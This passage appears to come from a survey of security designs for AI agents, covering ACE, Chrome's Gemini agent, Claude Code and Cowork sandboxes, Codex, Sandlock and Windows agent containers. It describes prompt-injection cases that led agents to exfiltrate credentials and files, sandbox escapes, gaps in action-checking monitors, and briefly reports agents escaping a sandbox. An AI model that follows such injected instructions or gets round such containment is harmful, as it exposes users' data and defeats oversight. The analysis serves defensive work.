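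The concrete planner then looks for an installed app to fill each role. A model compares one invented app with one installed app at a time and answers yes or no. Quick Ride's description can still exaggerate what the app does, but the model never reads it while judging Metro Hail, so the description cannot cause the model to reject Metro Hail. If several apps fit, ACE gives priority to combinations that need fewer permissions, according to the longer first version of the paper, *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025).

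Finally, the executor runs the program. Each app gets its own container with only the permissions it needs, and a central orchestrator carries all messages and checks their types. When Quick Ride returned instructions instead of a number, the user saw a type error for Quick Ride and the correct fare for Metro Hail. The type check is less useful for apps that return text, since a malicious instruction is also valid text. For those apps, the protection comes from the fixed program, because no model uses an app's output to choose the next step.

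For the mail and invoices, the program would fetch the messages, summarise them and save the attachments. It would contain no step for sending mail, so an e-mail that asks for the other twenty-nine would not change the steps ACE takes. The e-mail could still distort the summary, because the app that writes the summary has to read it.

### Checking where data may go

Before running the program, ACE checks whether private data could reach an app that should not have it. The user attaches labels to data, such as medical, financial or personal, and each app has a clearance, the set of labels it may receive. If a step passes several pieces of data to an app, their combined labels must lie within the clearance:

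labels(x₁) ∪ … ∪ labels(xₙ) ⊆ clearance(app)

Suppose a program loads bank details, labelled financial, and passes them to a mail app cleared only for personal data. ACE rejects the program before it runs. ACE also gives whatever an app returns all the labels in that app's clearance, because the app might have drawn on any data it can access. This is cautious but imprecise, since even a newsletter counts as financial from then on if the mail app that fetched it is cleared for financial data.

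A loop might send an empty variable to the internet and then load the bank details into it, so that the second pass leaks them. ACE therefore repeats its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing. It also tracks indirect leaks, in which a program never copies a secret but takes different branches depending on its value.

In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues warn that the check will miss a leak if the user fails to label a source. They also exclude attacks that break out of a container or infer information from the host's behaviour. In the final version, they add that they cannot formally guarantee the data-flow rules because Python is too complex to analyse completely. They suggest using a purpose-built language instead.

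### What ACE achieves and costs

None of the 1,054 InjecAgent attacks made ACE run the attacker's app with any of the models tested. Li and colleagues also tried the attacks on a small model that other researchers had trained to tell instructions from data, and 7 per cent succeeded. In 2,000 trials on another collection of attacks, Agent Security Bench, ACE ran an attacker's app three times. They do not count these as failures, because the app's description suited the user's task and the injected text played no part. That is reasonable for the test, but the three cases also show that an attacker can get a malicious app chosen by giving it the description of a useful one.

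ACE's perfect score follows largely from its design. The attacks in the collection try to make a model call an extra tool after reading a tool's output, which no model in ACE can do. The test is better evidence that Li and colleagues implemented the design correctly than that a determined attacker could not find another way to compromise ACE.

ACE completed fewer tasks as a result. It chose the right app and ran it without error in about 84 per cent of the InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o, but only about 60 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. Li and colleagues also tested ACE on three of the task sets that Wu and colleagues had used. With GPT-4.1, it solved 95 per cent of the tasks with one tool, 80 per cent of those with 26 tools and 86 per cent of the database questions. IsolateGPT had scored 100, 100 and 95 per cent with an older model. The scoring may differ in detail, but the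 gap fits the main weakness of planning first, which is that the plan has to rely on assumptions about what the tools look like.

The next table shows what each stage protects and how long it took with GPT-4.1.

| Stage | What it protects | One tool | 26 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract plan | No app can change the steps | 4.3 s | 5.0 s |
| Concrete plan and data check | No app can exclude another, and labelled data go only to cleared apps | 1.8 s | 10.8 s |
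| Execution | Apps can exchange data only through the orchestrator | 5.6 s | 5.4 s |

The concrete plan becomes more expensive to produce as tools are added, because each invented app is compared with every plausible installed one. The average cost per query rose from 1 cent to 27 cents. Most of the execution time went to starting containers and passing messages between them.

Li and colleagues compare ACE's average of 21 seconds on the 26-tool tasks with 127 seconds for IsolateGPT. This overstates ACE's advantage, because the 127 seconds come from IsolateGPT's two largest queries, while its average for the whole set was 65. The choice of model also affects the times. With one tool, ACE took 12 seconds on GPT-4.1, whereas VanillaGPT, which has no isolation, took 32 on the older GPT-4.

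ACE handles one request at a time and leaves follow-up questions to future work. IsolateGPT supports them, so it is closer to the assistants people use.

### From apps to web pages

Planning first is harder in a browser. An agent with a mail app and a file app has a short list of possible actions with known effects, but a browser agent may not know in advance what a button on an unfamiliar website will do. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) observes that researchers have so far applied such designs only to simple settings with few, well-defined actions.

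A compromise is to let the planner examine page elements one by one instead of reading the whole page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) tests such a planner, INTACT. On 1,091 harmless tasks, it lost only a small share of what an ordinary planner could do. It roughly doubled the cost, though the median increase was only about a quarter of a cent. The delay is harder to accept, since each element added about 2.6 seconds to the planning.

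### Google's design for Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), from Google's Chrome security team, describes a looser form of separation for the Gemini agent in Chrome. The agent's main model reads web pages as it plans, so Google accepts that a page can manipulate the model and limits what a manipulated model can read and do.

Browsers already separate sites by origin, which is roughly a site's address, so that a page from one site cannot read another site's data. An agent that works across sites could undo this separation. To prevent this, Google uses Agent Origin Sets, two lists that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent may read pages from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on pages from origins on the second. If a page contains an advertisement from an origin on neither list, Chrome hides the advertisement from the model.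 A separate function, which never receives page content, decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task.

The other main limit is the User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that checks each action before Chrome takes it. It receives the user's goal and a summary of the proposed action, but no unfiltered page content, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. If it rejects an action, the main model must replan, and after repeated failures the main model can hand control back to the user. Parker credits part of the idea to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind prototype that, like ACE, turns the user's request into a program before it reads any outside data. Chrome's main model still chooses each step after reading the page, and the critic can only accept or reject each one.

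Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. The model has no direct access to the passwords. Any web address that the model writes itself must be a known public one, because an attacker could otherwise hide private data in it. Another classifier scans each page for prompt injection.

The first release was a simpler version of the design that tracked only the origins on which the agent may act. Google tests the system with automatically generated attacks and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious flaws. But Parker gives no figures for how many attacks succeed or how many tasks the limits disrupt.

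The origin lists would give little protection to a user who reads mail in the browser. The mail site has to be on the list for acting as well as the list for reading, and all thirty messages come from that one origin. If one message contains an instruction to forward the rest, the agent can follow it without leaving the permitted site, and only the critic, the classifier or the user's refusal can stop the forwarding.

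## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: where the agent loop runs

Google's agent in Chrome asks the user before it sends a message or makes a purchase. Anthropic's data on how people answer such prompts influenced the design of two of its agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on programmers' computers, while Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may never have used a command line.

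Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) compares Claude Code and Claude Cowork and describes several security failures. Anthropic sells both products and chose which failures to include. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) still welcomed the account in a blog post with the same title, because developers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to judge them.

### How people answer approval prompts

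Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because programmers can usually tell what a command will do. Users approved about 93 per cent of the prompts. Anthropic says it noticed within weeks that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

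The 93 per cent approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. The share of harmful commands that users approved would be more informative, but Anthropic does not give it. Still, prompts may add little protection when users approve so many of them. If people approved IsolateGPT's warnings at the same rate, about 7.1 per cent of the attacks in Wu and colleagues' test would have succeeded, barely below the maximum of 7.6 per cent.

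Experienced users let Claude Code proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to watch the whole run instead of judging each step. Anthropic doubts that this will keep working as models write longer commands and people run several agents at once.

Anthropic has also added an auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to allow each action. This model blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

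### A sandbox around each shell command

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. The agent loop runs as an ordinary process under the user's account. When the model issues a shell command, the loop runs it as a child process with limits that the operating system enforces. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is an open-source tool that restricts what a program can access and doesn't need administrator rights to run.

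The converter can then read most of the computer but write only inside the current project folder. It can reach the network only through a private channel to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested site's name against a list of permitted ones and asks the user about any new name. Every program the command starts inherits the same limits. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the PDF code can't plant malware elsewhere in the home folder, and can't contact their own server unless the user approves it.

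Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, a compromised command could send out any file it can read. If only the network were limited, the command could alter a script or setting that a program outside the sandbox later uses, and that program would have unrestricted network access.

Within these limits, Claude Code can run most commands without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, the number of prompts fell by 84 per cent, though its staff may use the tool differently from its customers. Many of the remaining prompts concern commands that need something outside the sandbox, and they deserve more attention than the old prompts did. Anthropic does not report how often users approve these requests, so it is unclear whether users are more careful with them.

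### What the sandbox leaves uncovered

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes several gaps. Users have to turn the sandbox on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code warns the user and by default runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, it can run again outside with the user's approval. Administrators can forbid both kinds of unsandboxed run, and probably should when nobody is watching the agent.

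The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files are outside it, as are MCP tools. The agent's own process enforces permission rules for these tools. When Claude works as a computer-use agent, it operates the user's real desktop and asks permission for each application.

The largest gap in protecting private data is read access. Under the documented defaults, a sandboxed command can read the files where programmers keep cloud passwords and the SSH keys they use to log in to other computers. It also inherits any credentials in the Claude Code process's environment. Only the network limit prevents the command from sending the keys anywhere. Anthropic's 2025 announcement said that a compromised Claude Code could not steal the user's SSH keys, which is true under these defaults only if the network limit holds. Users can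 list folders that sandboxed commands may not read.

The network limit also has weaknesses. The proxy reads the name of the requested site but does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com may allow data to leak, and that a program can sometimes hide its real destination behind a permitted name. An organisation can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but it must then trust that proxy with everything it reads.

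Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses sandboxing tools similar to Claude Code's but has safer defaults. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes Seatbelt on macOS, and Landlock and seccomp on Linux. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) also covers bubblewrap and a Windows version of the sandbox. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only inside a Linux environment. According to OpenAI, Codex's standard mode on a user's own computer lets commands write in the workspace and blocks network access until the user enables it. Codex asks for permission when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and users can let a reviewer agent answer instead. A full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the permission prompts.

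Codex therefore runs in a sandbox by default, unlike Claude Code. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes stricter rules for the company's own staff, which prohibit full access, allow expected network destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

### A process that limits itself, or a parent that limits its child

Claude Code's file tools run in the parent process, so the sandbox, which restricts only child processes, does not cover them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes two ways to add a sandbox to an existing agent. In "wrap-the-child", the parent starts each command under restrictions and keeps its own rights. In "self-confinement", the agent gives up some of its own file and network access after it starts.

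Wrapping the child process lets the developer give each tool its own limits. The invoice converter might get access to one folder and no network, while the mail tool might get a connection to one mail server. But the parent process, which runs the agent loop, can still do everything the user can, so the loop remains trusted code. An attacker who compromises it can start the next command without limits.

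Self-confinement would cover the loop and its file tools, but the limits have to be loose because the process needs a connection to the model provider and access to every file a later task may require. With self-confinement, Sandlock can also apply only fixed rules, because the part that makes decisions while a program runs needs a separate parent process. A developer can combine the two methods or put the whole agent in an outer sandbox. Anthropic publishes its sandbox software separately, and users can wrap the entire Claude Code process in it.

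Sandlock is a sandbox for Linux that works without administrator rights. It adds about 5 milliseconds to each command, and a trivial command takes about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. An agent that runs fifty short commands would spend roughly a third of a second on them in Sandlock and 13 seconds in Docker. Such delays give developers a practical reason to choose a weaker boundary. Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock. The ten checks of its rules were simple tests of permitted and forbidden actions and did not include attacks by outsiders. Wang and Zheng treat flaws in the shared kernel as out of scope and recommend microVMs for running code from hostile strangers.

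### Cowork's first design: everything inside

Anthropic judged that Cowork's users could not evaluate shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The first version ran the entire agent in a virtual machine, using Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors. The agent loop ran inside it as an ordinary Linux program, with no access to the rest of the computer.

Cowork mounted the workspace folder the user selected in the virtual machine, along with the .claude folder, which holds the agent's settings. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. According to Anthropic, a manipulated model could damage only the workspace, at least until the user connected other services. Cowork also offers read-only mounts and mounts where the agent can change files but not delete them.

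Anthropic saw a further advantage in Cowork's first design, which had no privileged process outside the sandbox to decide whether each command had to run inside it. Claude Code has such a process, and a prompt injection or a tired user can cause it to make an exception.

A virtual machine doesn't protect a folder that persists after the machine stops. Anthropic warns that an instruction hidden in a workspace file or an agent's saved notes can return to the model's context in every later session. Restarting the virtual machine would not remove the instruction.

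### Moving the loop and the tools outside

In Cowork's first design, if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and could not help the user find the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Now, if the virtual machine fails, the agent can still answer questions, read files in the connected folders and fetch web pages.

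Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when Anthropic updated the virtual machine. Some could not work there because they had to reach a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

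By October 2026, Anthropic had also introduced Cowork sessions that run on its own servers. The *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes these as the default, with local sessions still available for existing desktop installations.

| | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork, first design | Cowork, later local design | Cowork in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent loop** | User's computer, outside the sandbox | Virtual machine | User's computer, outside the virtual machine | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
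| **Shell commands** | Operating-system sandbox | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | The same sandbox as the loop |
| **Local MCP servers** | Outside the sandbox | Virtual machine | Outside the virtual machine | Outside the sandbox, on the user's computer |
| **Limits on the agent's file tools** | Rules in the agent | Mounted folders | Rules in the agent | Rules in the desktop app |

Anthropic says that moving the loop had "minimal security impact" because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. This is reasonable for shell commands, which run whatever the model writes, and for programs such as the PDF converter, which process files from strangers. The loop, by contrast, is Anthropic's own code, which the company can review.

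But the move gave up the property Anthropic had valued in the first design, because a process outside the virtual machine again decides what the agent may do. That process reads and writes files in the connected folders, and rules in the application, not the hypervisor, keep it out of other folders. The program might, for example, check a path before following a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. The agent could then open a file outside the permitted folder. NanoClaw's host program had several flaws of this general kind.

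Moving the tool servers probably cost more than moving the loop. A local MCP server usually contains other people's code and has all the user's rights. The invented figures used earlier show the difference. Suppose the virtual machine holds the mail and the invoice folder, worth 50 of the 100 points, and the mail tool is a local MCP server:

first design: (2% + 3% + 1%) × 50 + 0.5% × 100 = 3.5 points

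later design: 3% × 50 + (2% + 1%) × 100 + 0.5% × 100 = 5.0 points

The loop accounts for 0.5 of the additional 1.5 points and the mail tool for 1.0. The later design still does better than a single process, at 6.0. If a remote service handles the mail and can reach only the 40 points of mail, the total falls to 3.8. Anthropic's judgement therefore holds up fairly well for a user who installs no local tools, but the virtual machine helps much less when a user installs many of them.

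The cloud version puts the loop and the code back inside one boundary, without the risk that a fault on the user's computer stops the agent. A proxy outside the sandbox controls all traffic leaving it. The sandbox holds only temporary tokens, and the credentials for connected services never enter it. If the agent needs a local file, it must request it through the desktop app, which permits access only to folders the user has connected. The disadvantage is that Anthropic's servers process every file the agent opens. Users on the individual plans, Pro and Max, can no longer run new tasks locally. Only tasks they started on the device before 6 October 2026 still run there.

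### Settings that took effect before consent

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in what Claude Code did before the user agreed to trust a project. When a programmer opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it, but by then it had already read the project's settings, which can include commands that run automatically. Someone who shared a project could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who opened it, even if that person intended to refuse.

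The trust prompt was meant to be the security boundary, but Claude Code read or ran parts of a project's settings before showing it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything in those settings. It advises developers to be as cautious about opening a project, loading settings and accepting connections from the same machine as they are about requests from the internet. OpenClaw's developers had to correct the same misplaced trust in local connections.

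### An attack that arrived through the user

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an employee would fall for a harmful request. The employee received an e-mail that looked like an ordinary appeal for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When the team repeated it, the agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

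Anthropic's defences inside the model mainly detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants. In this case the user had typed the instruction, so there was no conflict to detect. The model resists ordinary prompt injection better, but not completely, and an attacker can easily make repeated attempts by sending a hundred e-mails. On one public test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt.

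Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model would have worked, either a file boundary that hides the credentials or egress control that blocks the transfer. Claude Code's standard sandbox provides only the egress control, because commands can read the credentials by default. Its proxy would have paused the transfer to an unknown site and asked the user whether to allow it, but this user already believed the task was legitimate. An administrator can set the proxy to refuse unknown sites without asking, which is safer against this attack.

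After the exercise, the team discussed the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and somebody noticed that other agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the discussion to tell whether any of those agents picked up the text.

### Files that left through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine could send data only to permitted domains, which had to include Anthropic's own because the agent cannot work without the model. Willison reports that the company PromptArmor found a way to exploit this. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for an attacker's Anthropic account. The model followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage.

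The proxy worked as intended. It found the destination, Anthropic's domain, on the list and let the files through. Anthropic now describes each entry on such a list as permission to use every function available at that address. The mail example has the same weakness, because a connection that lets an agent read one mailbox may also let it log in to another.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's services. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to the virtual machine, so a key from another account no longer works. The check had to happen on the user's side because a request from Cowork looks like any other request when it reaches Anthropic's servers.

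Wang and Zheng likewise argue that controlling access by address is not enough, and Sandlock can also restrict the kinds of request a program sends and the parts of a site it can send them to. A rule against file uploads would have stopped this leak, but it would also have blocked the user's own uploads. Anthropic's fix is more precise because it distinguishes between accounts. But Anthropic's proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who gained administrator rights there could probably interfere with it.

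Some traffic also bypasses the virtual machine. Pluto Security judged the machine's boundary solid but found that web search avoided all three layers of its network controls. An owner therefore can't assume that the same list applies to every connection the agent makes.

### Security software that cannot see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. The virtual machine that isolates Cowork's agent also prevents this software from inspecting what the agent does. The software can detect only a single hypervisor process, whether the agent is renaming invoices or running malware.

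Administrators can export records of the agent's actions, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Anthropic's June 2026 *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs. By October, Anthropic had added it to the interface that companies use for compliance records. The endpoint software still can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and it can't monitor cloud sessions at all.

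Isolation makes an agent's actions harder to monitor, which matters more to an organisation with a security team than to a person at home. A company that forbids isolated agents for this reason, and allows an agent to run directly on employees' computers instead, can see more of what the agent does but loses the containment that isolation provides. Recording every action at the boundary, where the agent requests a file or a connection, would preserve some visibility and some containment.

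### Standard tools held, custom code failed

Anthropic finds that the standard isolation tools in its products (hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor) were dependable, while its own settings loader and proxy failed. gVisor sits between a container and the host's kernel, and isolates the code that Claude runs in Anthropic's chat service. Attackers have tested the standard tools for much longer, so developers should write as little of the isolation boundary as possible themselves.

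GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw in the sandbox software that Anthropic released for general use. The software did not properly enforce the network limit when the owner had permitted no domains. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) describes another flaw, in the proxy that checks Claude Code's outgoing connections. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

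Some of the standard tools held because nobody needed to break them. An attacker who can send files through an approved domain has no reason to attack the hypervisor. The phishing exercise did not depend on a coding error. Past reliability is also becoming a weaker guide because models are getting better at finding and combining flaws, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their sandbox in July.

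That same month, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Anthropic's finding had limits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Cowork's local virtual machine on the Mac had the computer's whole file system mounted with write access. Only the virtual machine's administrator account was supposed to reach it, but a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let an ordinary program gain administrator rights. The agent could then read and change files across the Mac, including saved login keys.

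Anthropic had written in May that the first version's virtual machine could see only the selected folder and the .claude folder. Either that description was wrong or a later version widened the access. The hypervisor held, but the Linux kernel, also a standard tool, failed. The flaw inside the virtual machine gave access to the host because of what Anthropic had chosen to mount. Keeping the agent loop inside the virtual machine would not have helped by itself, since the flaw was there.

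Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw put about 500,000 Mac users at risk. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, although the next version ran sessions in the cloud by default. The Next Web says that people who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they restrict the mounts and settings themselves. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) covers a separate flaw in the Windows version's host service. Anthropic does not consider this flaw a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the computer.

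### Why many developers still use no sandbox

SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox, runs all of Claude Code inside the microVM, as Cowork's first design did. Of the 68 people in his survey, 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, who could give more than one reason, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

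Prasakis suspects that the true share of sandbox users is lower than the 38 per cent he found, because a third of his respondents worked in security. But it could also be higher, because some respondents may not have counted the sandbox built into their agent. The 26 who reported using a sandbox mostly named separate products, such as Docker Sandboxes and full virtual machines, and 7 of the 35 who reported never using one said the built-in sandbox was enough. If those seven had it turned on, the share would be 33 of 68, or 49 per cent.

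The 33 current and former users mostly complained about problems in everyday work. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Prasakis therefore made SideKernel mount the current folder automatically and open network ports without asking, and he accepts the added risk. A proxy on the host adds Claude's credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent doesn't hold them except during a first login inside the sandbox.

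SideKernel also has a switch that cuts off the internet but leaves Anthropic's domain reachable, because the agent needs its model. Cowork leaked files through this same exception, so the switch protects data fully only if something also checks whose account each request uses. The credential proxy would be the obvious place for that check. Nobody has yet formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

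## Windows: a separate account for the agent and a protected store for its memory

The people in Prasakis's survey mostly complained about sandboxes they had to install and adjust themselves. An operating system can provide the isolation instead, as Windows 11 has begun to do. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an agent workspace, in which an agent has its own user account and desktop. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, a computer-use agent that clicks, types and scrolls through the user's applications and files.

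### A second user on the same computer

IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that on Windows, too, an agent normally inherits the permissions of the account that starts it. In an agent workspace, Windows instead gives the agent a standard account, which has no administrator rights. The user can share files with that account as they would with a relative or colleague who uses the same computer.

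Windows also gives the agent a separate session with its own desktop, where it can work in applications without taking over the user's mouse. The agent has only limited access to what the user is doing. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a session is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks.

Suppose the user asks Copilot Actions to summarise today's mail and file the invoices. The agent opens a mail program on its own desktop, where the user presumably has to sign in first because the agent's account does not share the user's saved logins. When the agent needs to save the invoices in Documents, Windows prompts the user for permission. A single permission covers six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, decide each time or never allow it. The first preview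 lacked this choice, and turning on the workspace gave the agent access to all six folders.

### What the account adds

Microsoft publishes a list of the Windows security boundaries where it intends to fix sufficiently serious flaws. The list includes the boundaries between users, between sessions and between processes. For the process boundary, however, Microsoft promises only to keep out an "unauthorized" process, and Windows generally lets programs running under the same account inspect each other.

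An attacker who took over the invoice converter in a workspace would therefore need a flaw in Windows to read the user's login keys or browser memory. Provos and colleagues relied on the same kind of boundary when they ran OpenSSH's unprivileged process under an otherwise unused account. That account had access only to an empty folder, while an agent's account may have access to six folders that contain files.

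A second account also makes the logs more useful. If an agent running under the user's account deletes a folder, the logs attribute the deletion to the user. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) explains that Windows attributes everything done in the workspace to the agent's own identity. Administrators can turn the workspace off with central policies and follow the agent in their usual event logs, which should show them more than they can see of an agent inside Cowork's virtual machine.

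But the log shows which account acted, not where the instruction came from. If the agent forwards twenty-nine e-mails because the thirtieth contained an instruction to do so, the entry looks the same as it would if the user had asked for it.

### What a manipulated agent can still reach

Microsoft warns that prompt injection, through a document or anything else on the screen, can lead an agent to send out data or install malware, and advises people to understand these risks before they turn the feature on. The separate account limits the damage to what the agent's account can reach, which in this example includes the mailbox and the six folders. It does not prevent the injection itself.

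Copilot Actions may ask for approval before a sensitive step. Microsoft's stated goals include having users approve every request for their data and every action, which is hard to reconcile with an option to always allow access. Asking every time risks the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw among Claude Code users.

Six folders is a lot of data. Assume, with the invented figures used earlier, that they hold the invoices and 30 of the 50 points assigned to everything else, and that the agent loop and all its tools run under the agent's account:

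expected loss = (2% + 3% + 1%) × 80 + 0.5% × 100 = 5.3 points

This scores 6.0, only slightly better than the single process. A careful owner could lower the figure to 3.5, the same as NanoClaw's, by refusing access to the six folders and sharing only an invoice folder with the agent's account.

The agent can also write to these folders. If a manipulated agent left a harmful program on the user's desktop and the user opened it, the program would run under the user's account, outside the workspace. Agents can also open any folder that every account on the computer can read, and by default can use any application installed for all users.

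By default, Windows runs registered MCP servers under the agent's account, behind the same boundary, if their developers have packaged them in the required format. Anthropic, by contrast, runs Cowork's local servers outside the virtual machine. MCP bundles, a common package format, cannot yet run in the Windows workspace, but a setting meant for testing lets them run with fewer restrictions.

The servers share one weakness with the tools inside a NanoClaw container. Windows grants file access to the whole application, not to each server it uses. If the user lets a file tool open Documents to save invoices, the mail tool and every other server in the same application can open Documents too. They also have internet access, so a malicious server could send the files out. Preventing this would require a separate account for each server or egress control.

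### What had shipped by late 2026

Microsoft's guide to the agent workspace, last updated in December 2025, describes the feature as a preview for Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. The workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

Microsoft has since released a broader toolkit, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files, applications and networks an agent may use, and the operating system enforces the list. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four kinds of container:

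| Option | Where the agent's code runs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Its own account and desktop | Preview when last described, off by default |
| MXC process container | A restricted process in the user's session | Released |
| MXC session container | Its own account, desktop and clipboard | Released |
| MXC container for Linux tools | A Linux environment inside Windows | Released |
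| MXC microVM | A small virtual machine | Experimental |

Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) dates the release to 7 October. MXC protects users only when an application has adopted it. GitHub Copilot, Codex and OpenClaw already have, and Claude Code is due to do so. Adopting MXC does not necessarily give an agent its own account. For example, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), Copilot's command-line version uses the process container, which responds faster but stays in the user's session. Microsoft has also postponed the company-wide controls that would separate an agent's activity from an employee's.

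The toolkit is new, and in the June preview Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC configuration as a security boundary and acknowledged that some rules were too permissive. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that the filter for outgoing connections did not yet work, which is a serious gap for an agent that reads private mail.

Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the release. The personal notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* say that the underlying isolation methods did not change with it, and recommend using MXC to prevent accidents rather than to stop a determined attacker. According to the notes, one programmer counted about 350,000 lines of code in MXC, and another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Even half would be a lot for code that has to enforce the rules.

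### Recall's first database

An agent account controls who can open a file, but an agent's memory must also stay safe while a program is using it. Microsoft's Recall shows how difficult this is. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search the result. It doesn't act on what it stores, so it isn't an agent, but a personal agent that remembered its user's work would need a similar record.

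Two weeks before Microsoft's planned launch of Recall in June 2024, researchers found that preview versions stored screenshots in an unencrypted database, according to Slashdot's *Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected By Windows' New Recall AI*. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a program that copied everything Recall had recorded. Recall relied on the ordinary boundary between user accounts, which does not protect a user's files from programs that user runs. Any malware the user ran could therefore collect months of private messages and documents at once, without waiting for the user to reopen them.

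Microsoft postponed the launch and redesigned the storage. SecurityWeek reported that the new version would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that users could remove it completely. Microsoft released it in April 2025.

### From the enclave to the screen

The redesigned Recall encrypts every screenshot. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that a security chip protects the encryption keys and that only code in an enclave can use them. The enclave is an area of memory that the hypervisor separates from the rest of Windows, so ordinary programs cannot read it, even with administrator rights. Before Recall shows anything, the user must sign in with Windows Hello, for example by face or fingerprint. The enclave then decrypts what the user requested and releases only that.

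But the user wants to see the screenshots, so a program outside the enclave has to display them. As Voss explains on a personal website, this program runs with the user's ordinary rights and holds the decrypted images and text in its memory while the timeline is open.

In March 2026, Hagenah showed that other software running under the same account could get into the display program after the user signed in. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that this software could then extract the entire database, not just the screenshots on view. The attack required no administrator rights and did not break the encryption. Hagenah calls the enclave "rock solid" and blames the unprotected display program. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, confirmed the finding, according to daily.dev.

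Hagenah also reported that software running under the user's account could delete Recall's records and read some screenshots and metadata without Windows Hello. Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws* says the exposed images included the latest cached screenshot. These problems affect much less data, but requiring the user to sign in does not prevent them.

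### Microsoft's reply

Hagenah sent Microsoft his report and source code on 6 March. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". In late September, The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported that Microsoft still maintained that the feature worked as designed.

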